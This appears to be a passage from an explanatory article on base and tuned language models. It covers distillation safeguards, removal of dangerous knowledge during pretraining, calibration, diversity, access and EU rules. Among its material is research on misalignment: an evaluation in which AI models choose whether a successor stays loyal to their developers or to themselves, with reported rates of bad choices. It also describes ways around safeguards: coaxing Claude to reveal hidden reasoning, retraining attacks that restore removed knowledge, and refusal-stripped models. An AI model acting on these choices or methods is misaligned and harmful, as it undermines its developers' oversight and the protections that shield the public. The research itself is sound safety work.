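Anthropic says that another restriction, introduced from late August 2026, is meant to prevent distillation, which is training one model on the output of another. A rival that collects enough good answers from Claude can train its own model to imitate them at a fraction of the cost of developing the same abilities from scratch.

The most valuable text for this purpose is the reasoning that Claude writes before its answer. Anthropic returns this reasoning to developers in an encrypted "thinking block." The developer's software can't read the block but sends it back with the rest of the conversation on the next turn, and Anthropic's servers decrypt it for the model to use. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes how a user could get Claude to print its reasoning in readable text by editing the conversation before the block. Distillers did this on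 an industrial scale, sometimes through thousands of fake accounts.

When a thinking block comes back, Anthropic's servers now compare the system prompt, the available tools and the earlier messages with those Claude had when it wrote the block. If any of these has changed, the request fails, unless the developer has chosen to have the block removed. The rule first applied only to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, because Anthropic saw the most abuse from them. With Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it covers every account. On several recent models, a thinking block also works only in the account that produced it or a linked one, so distillers who are banned can't open a new account and use the blocks they have already collected.

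Anthropic concedes that people also edit earlier turns for good reasons. Software may shorten a long conversation to save money, insert reminders, or change the available tools partway through. Anthropic has built replacements for these edits, but a developer who drops the thinking blocks instead may pay for many more output tokens. With a completion model, the whole conversation was a text file that the developer could edit freely.

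Anthropic also justifies the restriction on safety grounds, since a model trained on Claude's reasoning could gain its abilities without the safeguards against cyberattacks and weapons development. That concern is fair, but the company is clearly protecting its business as well. One of its classifiers blocks requests that could help develop competing AI models, which its commercial terms restrict. A better chatbot from a competitor would threaten Anthropic's sales, but it would not obviously endanger anyone.

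Companies may also withhold base models to stop rivals from training on the output, though this is an inference. Neither Anthropic's explanation of its distillation rules nor OpenAI's 2023 announcement mentions this motive. It is plausible because a rival could use an interface to a base model to generate endless text in any style. If the interface also reported the probability of each token, the rival could see how the model ranked the alternatives at every position, which is far more informative for training than the chosen token alone.

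Fear of distillation doesn't explain well why companies withhold base models. Distillers mostly want reasoning and skill at long tasks, which a model gets largely from post-training, so a hosted base model would be a worse target than the assistants these companies already sell. When OpenAI made the Completions API a legacy product in 2023, it also said it was working on adding token probabilities to the chat interface. Token probabilities make a model easier to copy, so OpenAI would hardly have planned to add them if copying were its main worry.

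The commercial argument is much stronger for withholding a base model's weights. A rival that downloads them gets the product of pretraining and can tune it into a competing assistant without having to imitate the model.

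## Removing dangerous knowledge before the model is finished

Tuning mostly leaves a base model's knowledge in place, and a filter on a company's servers can't screen the output of a model whose weights people have already downloaded. Developers can also change what the model learns. If a model never learned how to make a virus more infectious, it can't explain how from memory, whether or not developers trained it to refuse.

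### Filtering the training data

The most direct method is to remove documents on a dangerous subject before pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, varying only the filtering.

The filter has two stages. First, a program searches each document for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen", and keeps every document with fewer than two of them. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed this stage. A small classifier then separates the worrying documents in the remainder from harmless biology ones. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

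For most of the training text, the researchers used the blocklist alone and removed every document it flagged, 8.42% of the total. For the selected text at the end of training, they used the blocklist alone for one model, which removed 9.36%, and both stages for another, which removed 4.96%.

A model can score 46% on the standard multiple-choice test of this kind of biology by always picking the longest of the four answers. To measure what the filtered models still knew, O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that hid the options and compared the probabilities the model assigned to each answer. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. The researchers saw no loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

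The team also tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on 305 million tokens of biology papers. The models resisted this for more than ten times as long as models protected by the best post-training methods. One of those methods, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes harmful text. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but taught the filtered models nothing about the removed subject.

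The 305 million tokens are only about 0.06% of the models' pretraining data, and the attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker's main difficulty would be finding good text, and they note that the collection they used cost more than $200,000 to make, including the test questions. That cost may overstate the difficulty, since much of the collection's text came from published papers.

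The team also tried adding false biology to the training data to teach the filtered models wrong answers. This often raised the models' scores instead, perhaps because they learned enough about the subject, even from false biology, to guess better.

OpenAI filtered the pretraining data of its gpt-oss models before it published their weights. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company reused filters from GPT-4o and focused on hazardous biological knowledge. To simulate an attacker, OpenAI then tuned the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Its safety advisers concluded that even this version did not reach the company's "High" risk threshold in either field.

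That is reassuring about the model, but it shows little about the filter's effect, because OpenAI doesn't compare the model with an unfiltered version. O'Brien and colleagues complain that the large developers who mention such filtering don't explain exactly what they removed, how much, or how they checked that it worked.

### Keeping knowledge in removable modules

Filtering the training data removes the knowledge for everyone, including vaccine researchers. A company that wanted to offer them a version that knows virology and everyone else a safer one would have to pretrain twice, and every further combination of subjects would need another run. OpenAI used 2.1 million GPU-hours to train gpt-oss-120b, so five differently filtered versions of that model would take about 10.5 million.

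*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules, which trains a single model with a separate removable part for each dangerous subject. Most of the researchers work at AE Studio, an American software company. Two of the others, who work at Anthropic or independently, contributed to the earlier work behind GRAM.

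Each layer of a language model contains a block of parameters called an MLP. GRAM keeps this block as a shared core and adds a much smaller one for each subject. If h is the input to the block, the output is:

output = E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + … + mₙEₙ(h)

E₁ is the core, which is always on. E₂ to Eₙ are the modules, and each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off.

When a batch of training text is about virology, the software turns on the virology module alongside the network's shared core. Training always updates the module but updates the core only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). When the batch is ordinary text, training updates the core. In a fifth of those batches, the software also turns on one randomly chosen module, so that the core learns to work with or without it. Before release, the company deletes the virology module, which should remove most of what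 the model learned only from virology papers.

To measure how much knowledge is left, Roland and colleagues compare the stripped model with a normal one trained on all the data. If the stripped model predicts virology papers as well as the normal model did 40% of the way through training, it has a compute ratio of 0.4. A model that has never seen a subject will usually score well above 0, because predicting a virology paper partly means predicting ordinary English. In a small test on children's stories, a model trained without any stories about deadlines scored 0.65 on them, and GRAM with its deadline module off scored 0.61.

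The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and 160 million tokens on four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, a stand-in for specialised code. GRAM closely matched five separately filtered models on the subjects it kept and those it removed, using a fifth of their combined training compute. Each of the four modules can be switched on or off, so one training run can produce 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model.

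In tests on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, larger models lost more knowledge of the removed subjects, compared with a normal model, and performed similarly to it on everything else. Roland and colleagues suspect that small models mostly learn general language from any text, while large ones also learn what is specific to a subject.

GRAM's advantage over filtering was clearest when the researchers labelled only half of the training data. A filter lets unlabelled virology papers through, so the model learns from them. GRAM turns on every module for unlabelled text, and the virology module, which has already specialised, seems to absorb most of what the model learns from the virology papers. The average compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering. No classifier will label trillions of tokens perfectly, so this advantage matters in practice.

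When all the data was labeled, a simpler method did about as well as GRAM. The researchers trained a model on filtered data, froze it, and then trained a small add-on for each subject, though the add-ons interfered with one another when several were on. A company that only wants to publish a safer model may not need either method, since filtering alone produces one in a single training run. GRAM is more useful to a company that also wants to give vetted customers access to the dangerous knowledge, or that can't label its data reliably.

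Roland and colleagues expect that attackers with more training tokens would recover some of the removed knowledge, as they would from a filtered model. The simulated attackers had only about half a million tokens per subject, roughly one six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. The experiments therefore don't fully support the claim by AE Studio's chief executive, Judd Rosenblatt, that the stripped model behaved as if it had never learned the information, even when simulated attackers tried to train it back in (AE Studio, 2026). Roland and colleagues also don't know whether instruction tuning or RLHF, the kind of training a commercial assistant would need, would weaken the separation.

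*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning. The model gets two sets of add-on weights, one to keep and one to discard. When the developers detect an example of unwanted behaviour, only the disposable set learns from it, with an update twice the usual size to make up for the one the other set misses. The method is meant to change how a model behaves rather than what it knows.

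### Adding examples of good conduct

Developers can influence behaviour during pretraining too. When a base model writes as an AI assistant, it draws on what its training text says about AI, including plenty of science fiction about machines that turn on their makers. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better examples would help.

Researchers pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. For one model, about 1% of the training data was synthetic news articles, lectures, stories and other documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and behaves well. Another model got documents about AIs that behave badly, and a third had most discussion of AI filtered out of its data. The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of choices between two actions. In one scenario, the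 assistant designs its own successor and can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to the assistant's own.

The table shows how often each base model picked the bad action. The researchers had written synthetic documents for the situations in the first set of questions but not for those in the second.

| Pretraining text | Bad choices, situations covered | Bad choices, new situations |
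|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and the effect lasted through post-training. The model trained with good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model, when both had identical post-training and a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. A company could also apply the method to a base model it already has, since adding the examples only in the last 1% of training gave 15.2% bad choices after post-training, close to the 13.2% from adding them throughout. The models with good examples lost two to four percentage points on average across seven tests of general ability.

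These results are promising, but choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well through a long task. Claude Opus 4.5 also wrote both sets of questions in the same format, so the new situations partly resembled the old ones. After post-training, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI chose badly less often than the ordinary model, which suggests that nobody understands the mechanism very well yet.

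The added stories about well-behaved AI assistants change what a raw model predicts an assistant will do, but someone who can send it any text can instead start a post by a criminal on a hacking forum. The stories probably do little to improve that character's behavior, and the model still contains whatever knowledge the criminal would have.

### Hacking skill in Kimi K3.1 Pro

Hacking knowledge is harder to remove than virology because so much of it is ordinary programming. The Chinese company Moonshot faced this problem with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it announced in October 2026. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws during training, although Moonshot hadn't intended to teach it to hack. The company traced the skill to security-related text in its general mid-training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement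 learning. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of its choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the results:

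| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

Without the cuts, the new training would have added 57.2 points to K3's score. The cuts reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but an attacker who fails with one flaw can often try another.

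Moonshot's aim was modest, however. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* quotes the company as saying it doesn't want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By that standard, the cuts made a difference, because they put K3.1 Pro behind DeepSeek's open model on this test instead of ahead of it.

It wasn't a full test of pretraining filters, either. In its launch post, Kimi describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of K3, so the cuts couldn't remove anything K3 had learned in pretraining. Filtering from the start might do more, but general code would still teach a model to read programs and find mistakes in them, which is a large part of hacking.

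GRAM's good results on cybersecurity don't contradict this. Roland and colleagues measured how well their models predicted research papers on the subject, and a model that does this poorly could still find a flaw in a program. They also warn that it may be impossible for any method to separate two abilities that overlap heavily.

### What the model can look up

A model can use dangerous information it never learned if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the filtered models each question with the abstract of a paper that contained the answer. The models did well. Circuit breaking made it harder for them to use the abstracts, but no defence worked when the researchers both supplied the abstracts and retrained the models.

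O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can find the right page for the model could also read it themselves. That is a fair answer for a single fact, but less so for a difficult paper that a beginner would need the model to explain. A company that hosts a filtered model could use this weakness to control access, by letting only vetted customers connect the model to a database of sensitive research.

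Filtering also works better on knowledge than on behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data from which toxic and other harmful text had been removed. These models weren't consistently harder to retrain for harmful purposes than models trained on unfiltered data. The researchers argue that this is because a technical fact appears in only a few documents, while a model doesn't need precise knowledge to be abusive or to try to help with a crime. Filtering out text about bioweapons would therefore not have prevented GPT-3's reply to Nabla's mock patient.

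Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) calls data curation an active research question rather than an established solution, even for specialised knowledge. The company publishes open-weight models, so it has good reason to want the method to work.

These filters don't make a base model more reliable. A model trained without virology papers can still respond to a quiz question with more questions. It can also repeat a stranger's phone number or a page of a novel, unless its developer removed those from the training data as well.

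## Who still gets base models, and why they want them

Along with its benefits, tuning makes a model's probabilities less trustworthy, narrows the range of things it writes, and can make it worse at picking up an unfamiliar pattern from examples. Most customers never notice, but some researchers and writers want the base model because it is better in these respects.

### Confidence before and after tuning

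A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort N answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / N) × |accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|, summing over the bins Bₘ

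Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 45 of them right (75%), then gives 40 answers with 60% confidence and gets 22 right (55%). The gaps are 0.15 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

The best-known comparison, now dated, is in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI tested GPT-4 on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The model's expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after it, or from under one percentage point to more than seven.

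A model can be well calibrated without knowing the answers. If it assigned a 25% probability to each option on a four-option test and was right a quarter of the time, its expected calibration error (ECE) would be zero. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, GPT-4's base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and the large improvement came with RLHF.

Unlike the training that follows it, pretraining rewards a model for matching its probabilities to how often each answer is right. Suppose a model can't distinguish between a group of questions, and answer A is right for 70% of them and answer B for the other 30%. If the model gives A a probability of p and B a probability of 1 − p, its average next-token loss is −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.7.

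Suppose reinforcement learning gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the average reward is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. With β = 0.1, the formula for the best tuned policy gives A a probability of 0.7e⁷ / (0.7e⁷ + 0.3e³), or about 99%. The tuned model is right about 70% of the time, up from 58% when it chose A 70% of the time and B 30%. But it is now badly overconfident, because it gives A a 99% probability when A has only a 70% chance of being right.

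*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of Mistral 7B. The version trained on preferences was significantly miscalibrated, while the base version and one with only supervised tuning did better. However, in *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the open model Olmo 2 after successive stages of post-training and found that every stage, including supervised tuning, damaged calibration.

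Tests can encourage overconfidence too. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can only help a model's score. It also cites evidence that tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's.

Tan and colleagues used base models to correct the overconfidence of tuned models. The tuned model answers a question, and the average probability the base model assigns to the answer's tokens serves as the confidence score. On TriviaQA, a question-answering dataset, this cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of the tuned Llama 3.1 8B from 0.173 to 0.031. On Natural Questions, another such dataset, the ECE fell from 0.453 to 0.246, which is still poor.

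A company could use the method without giving customers the base model, by running it privately and showing users only the score. Tan and colleagues also trained a small add-on that estimates the base model's score from the tuned model's internal activity, which adds almost no computation per answer. Rescaling the tuned model's own probabilities using labelled answers did better still on both sets of questions, with ECEs of 0.023 and 0.046. Calibration is therefore a good reason for a researcher to want a base model, but a weak reason to offer one to the public, who mostly read the answer and never see a probability.

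### Randomness and originality

Some tasks have no single right answer, and a model that always gives the same one is at a disadvantage on them. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the base versions of Llama 3.1 with four tuned versions at each of two sizes. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the tuned models strongly favoured 7, as people do, and Meta's own tuned version chose it most of the time. The base models also chose 7 more than any other number, but their choices were spread much more evenly.

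When West and Potts asked for ten random numbers in a row, the tuned models spread their choices more evenly, but mostly by avoiding repeats. Their most common result was a sequence with no repeated number, which true random draws would produce only about once in 650 tries. The base models' most common result was three repeats, the same as for true random draws.

Unpredictability matters more in games. Each model played 500 ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors against a program that had access to the model's probabilities and chose the best reply. In a second game, the model chose one of several hiding places and the program searched the one the model was most likely to choose. The table gives the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses for the 70-billion-parameter versions.

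| Version | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Base | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Supervised tuning only (Tulu-SFT) | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Full Tulu tuning | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's tuned version | −50.1 | −38.0 |
| Perfectly random player | 0.0 | 71.4 |

Few real opponents can read a model's probabilities, and an assistant that can run code could call a random number generator. West and Potts also suggest that being bad at such games may be good for safety, since mixed strategies are most useful in competitive and possibly deceptive settings.

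A random number generator is less help with poetry, where tuning also seems to reduce originality. The researchers had people compare four-line poems by the base model and two tuned models in four contests, each on a different topic. A base-model poem won for originality in every contest but never won for pleasantness. One also won a contest on overall preference, but base-model poems had the worst median rank on that measure, 10.5 out of 15. The experiment is small, with five poems per model in each contest, but it suggests a plausible reason why companies' tuning reduces originality. Raters' preferences correlated with pleasantness (rank correlation 0.34) but not with originality (−0.08), and RLHF trains on raters' preferences.

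Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, turned this idea into a formula. They suppose that raters reward an answer partly for its real quality and partly for being typical, which they measure by the base model's own log probability:

r(x, y) = quality(x, y) + α log π₀(y | x)

Substituting this reward into the formula for the best tuned policy gives:

π\*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(quality(x, y) / β)

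If several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, so tuning raises their original probabilities to a power greater than 1. Suppose a base model writes three equally good metaphors 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.3, the power is 3, and the tuned model writes them 78%, 17% and 5% of the time.

To check whether raters have this bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers that people had rated equally correct. The answer that was more typical for a base model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating, and they estimated α at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model. On this account, even a perfect reward model would narrow the output, because it would learn the raters' preference for familiar answers.

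### Sameness among assistants

Different assistants also resemble one another. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from more than 70 models. They scored the similarity of two answers by comparing numerical representations of their meaning, with 1 as the maximum. Answers from the same model to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases, and the averages between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same nine-word motto for a page about success and wealth.

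Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these scores are hard to interpret. Jiang and colleagues compared them with pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which score only about 0.1. But two answers to the same request share a subject and usually a format. When Schaeffer and colleagues paired answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, the median similarity was already 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. The original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains.

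The critics also object that nobody measured how varied people's answers would be. In their own sample of 750 metaphors about time from 15 assistants, 80.5% compared time to a river. That comparison goes back to Heraclitus, though, and people might use it nearly as often. The critics tried to collect human answers for comparison, but did not use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

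Assistants may be alike partly because their models share training data, so comparisons of base and tuned versions are better evidence of tuning's effect than the sameness alone. *Sample What You Say* (2026) cites a finding that tuned models collapse to one answer when asked for a random draw, even though they can describe the correct distribution, and that the collapse gets worse at every stage of post-training.

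### Recovering variety without a base model

The simplest way to get more varied answers from an assistant is to ask for several at once. Zhang and colleagues ask for five, each with a probability, and draw from the list. In creative writing, this produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking for one answer at a time, and recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. They found no loss of accuracy or safety.

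Asking the model for probabilities may not help much. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that asking only for all the answers did about as well or better. On one set of simple questions with up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the target when asked only for the answers and 87.2% when it also had to give probabilities. With Llama 8B, the two prompts performed almost equally.

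Rewording the request also helps. When Schaeffer and colleagues told 15 assistants to write as a poet known for startling imagery, one measure of variety, which estimates how many independent directions the answers spread in, rose from 13.8 to 44.8. But the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance, so much of the new variety may be in the wording.

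Someone who wants ten ideas for a birthday party can therefore get most of what they need from an assistant. These methods work less well for someone who needs answers in particular proportions. A researcher simulating a survey, for example, may want 60% of the simulated people to agree and 40% to disagree, and a model that gives more varied answers can still get those shares wrong.

### What researchers and writers do with them

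*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) tested a skill that matters for such simulations. Models were given a description and some examples, such as one person's answers to earlier survey questions, and had to predict what came next. In 76 comparisons across three model families, the tuned version was significantly less accurate than the base version in 35 and more accurate in 7. Two of those 7 involved predicting which chatbot answers a person would prefer, which is close to what the tuned models were trained to do. On ordinary tests of knowledge and ability, the tuned versions did at least as well as the base versions in nearly every case.

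Sorensen and colleagues suspect that tuning gives a model strong expectations that a few examples can't override. They tried a different kind of post-training, using data from more than 40 sources in which many answers are valid. The resulting models usually learned from examples as well as the base models did, and sometimes better. The training started from base weights, so even people who don't want to use a raw model may need one to build something other than a standard assistant.

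Researchers also need base models for comparison. They can't measure how tuning changed a model's toxicity, refusals or calibration without the untuned version, and many of the experiments described earlier required both.

Writers want base models mostly for their range of voices. West and Potts mention that the editors of *I Am Code*, a book of machine-written poetry, found that poems got worse as newer models became more aligned. Some writers use a tool called the Loom, which generates several continuations of a passage and arranges them in a tree. The writer follows one branch, discards others and can go back to an earlier fork. Base models tend to continue text in unexpected ways, which ruins a customer-service chat but is useful here because the writer reads every continuation and keeps only the good ones.

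Even enthusiasts had trouble using the GPT-4 base model. People who used it for open-ended writing found it much more capable than its predecessor but also more sensitive to the prompt. A small inconsistency in the text could spoil its output, and it sometimes generated a complaint about the gibberish it had just produced and then ended the document.

### Access by application

OpenAI never sold the general public access to the GPT-4 base model, but it let selected researchers use the model, including the team that compared URIAL with ordinary tuning. AI safety researchers and creative writers could also apply to use the earlier code-davinci-002, often called the GPT-3.5 base model, through an intermediary. The notice inviting them to apply, *Researchers and writers can apply for proxy access*, recommended the Loom for exploring questions with several answers.

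Such arrangements suit a model that is risky or confusing for most people but valuable to a few, since the provider knows its users and can revoke their access. The drawback is that the provider also chooses who examines its model. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) attributes gated releases to commercial concerns and growing worries about misuse, and warns that they can leave outsiders without enough access for important safety research. Users may also need permission to publish, and at least one user of the GPT-4 base model had to wait for OpenAI's approval before sharing its output.

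Until OpenAI retired davinci-002 in September 2026, any developer could pay to use that base model without a special application. But OpenAI rated the model's intelligence as "low" and gave its knowledge cutoff as September 2021, so it was a poor guide to what a current base model can do. In 2026, the practical way for most outsiders to get a base model is to download open weights.

### Access by download

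OpenAI's first large public argument over releasing base weights was about GPT-2. The company announced the model in February 2019 but published only the smallest of four versions, citing the risk that people would use the largest to produce misleading news, spam or impersonations. It released the second version in May, the third in August and the full 1.5-billion-parameter model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

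Critics thought the danger was exaggerated and the secrecy was bad for research. The delay could also restrict access only until someone else reproduced the model. In August 2019, two graduate students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a replication of the largest model, which they estimated would cost about $50,000 in cloud computing. The lack of visible misuse doesn't settle who was right, because the model may have been harmless or the delay may have given people time to prepare. But the staged release did let OpenAI see what happened with a weaker model before releasing a stronger one, which it couldn't undo.

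Open base models are now common. DeepSeek has offered base versions of its V4 models since April 2026 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell them as long as they keep the licence notice. Alibaba and Arcee AI also publish base models. Anyone with suitable hardware can get a recent one without asking permission.

Developers who publish base weights usually warn against using them directly in a product. EleutherAI, the research group that released GPT-J in 2021, wrote in the model card that the model was "not in itself a product" and that people should not use it for human-facing interactions. It advised against deploying the model without fine-tuning, supervision or moderation, and recommended having a person check the output. This leaves tuning and filtering to whoever builds the application, though they can run the model without doing either.

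In August 2025, OpenAI published two tuned models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, that anyone can download and modify. It did not publish the base models they came from.

### Whether withholding base weights achieves anything

Within two weeks of OpenAI's gpt-oss release, a researcher named Jack Morris published gpt-oss-20b-base, a version of the smaller model that he had retrained to continue ordinary text. Its weights differ from those of the original base model because they include changes from both OpenAI's post-training and Morris's retraining. But it no longer behaved like an assistant or refused requests reliably. If OpenAI withheld the original to keep people from having such a model, Morris's version was enough to defeat that purpose.

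People who only want to avoid refusals don't need a base model. The number of publicly shared models with their refusals stripped out grew from about 600 in 2024 to more than 6,000 by May 2026. Many are variants of the same few models, so the count is a better indicator of how routine the practice has become than of how many different capabilities are in circulation. Like helpful-only models, these models are usually more useful than a base model to someone with harmful aims.

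Once a company has published tuned weights, withholding the base version does little to stop a determined person. It also hinders researchers who want to know how OpenAI's tuning changed the model's calibration or its range of voices. They need the model from before the tuning and can't learn this from Morris's version, which is an imitation made afterwards.

The best argument for withholding a base model is that most people run what they download without changing it, so the default matters. A hobbyist who puts gpt-oss in a homework app gets a model that answers questions and declines some requests, whereas a base model chosen by mistake might continue a pupil's sad message with abuse. Removing refusals takes a deliberate step, even if it is a small one or someone else has already taken it and shared the result.

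That argument supports making the tuned version the obvious download and labelling the base version clearly, but it doesn't seem to support withholding the base version. People rarely deploy a file marked "base" by accident, and those who do soon notice that it doesn't answer their questions.

Staged release is a stronger argument for waiting. A company could publish the tuned model first, see how people misuse it, and release the base weights some months later, much as OpenAI released the different sizes of GPT-2 in stages. This would only delay researchers. But the first stage would mostly provide evidence about the tuned model and its modified versions. The company couldn't recall those if they proved unsafe, and if they proved safe enough, the base model probably would be too.

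Removing dangerous knowledge before release would reduce risk more than withholding the base model, at least for subjects such as virology, because it affects every model later made from the weights. It also leaves a company with less reason to withhold the base model. A company that releases an assistant without removing this knowledge has already released most of it.

### What EU law asks

The EU's AI Act regulates "general-purpose" models offered in the EU and doesn't distinguish between base models and tuned ones. A provider must document the model for regulators, give companies that build on it the information they need, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. A provider that releases the weights under a free and open licence is exempt from the documentation and information duties, but must still have the copyright policy and publish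 the summary.

The exemption doesn't apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of these models must also test them, reduce serious risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents. For open weights, some of this has to happen before release, because the provider can't fix copies other people already hold.

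A company that tunes someone else's base model doesn't usually take on all these duties. Under the European Commission's guidelines, it becomes the provider of a new model only if its training uses more than about a third of the computing used to train the original, and even then it is responsible only for its changes. Ordinary tuning, such as InstructGPT's, uses far less. But whoever turns the model into a chatbot must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, and has further duties if the product is for a high-risk use such as hiring.
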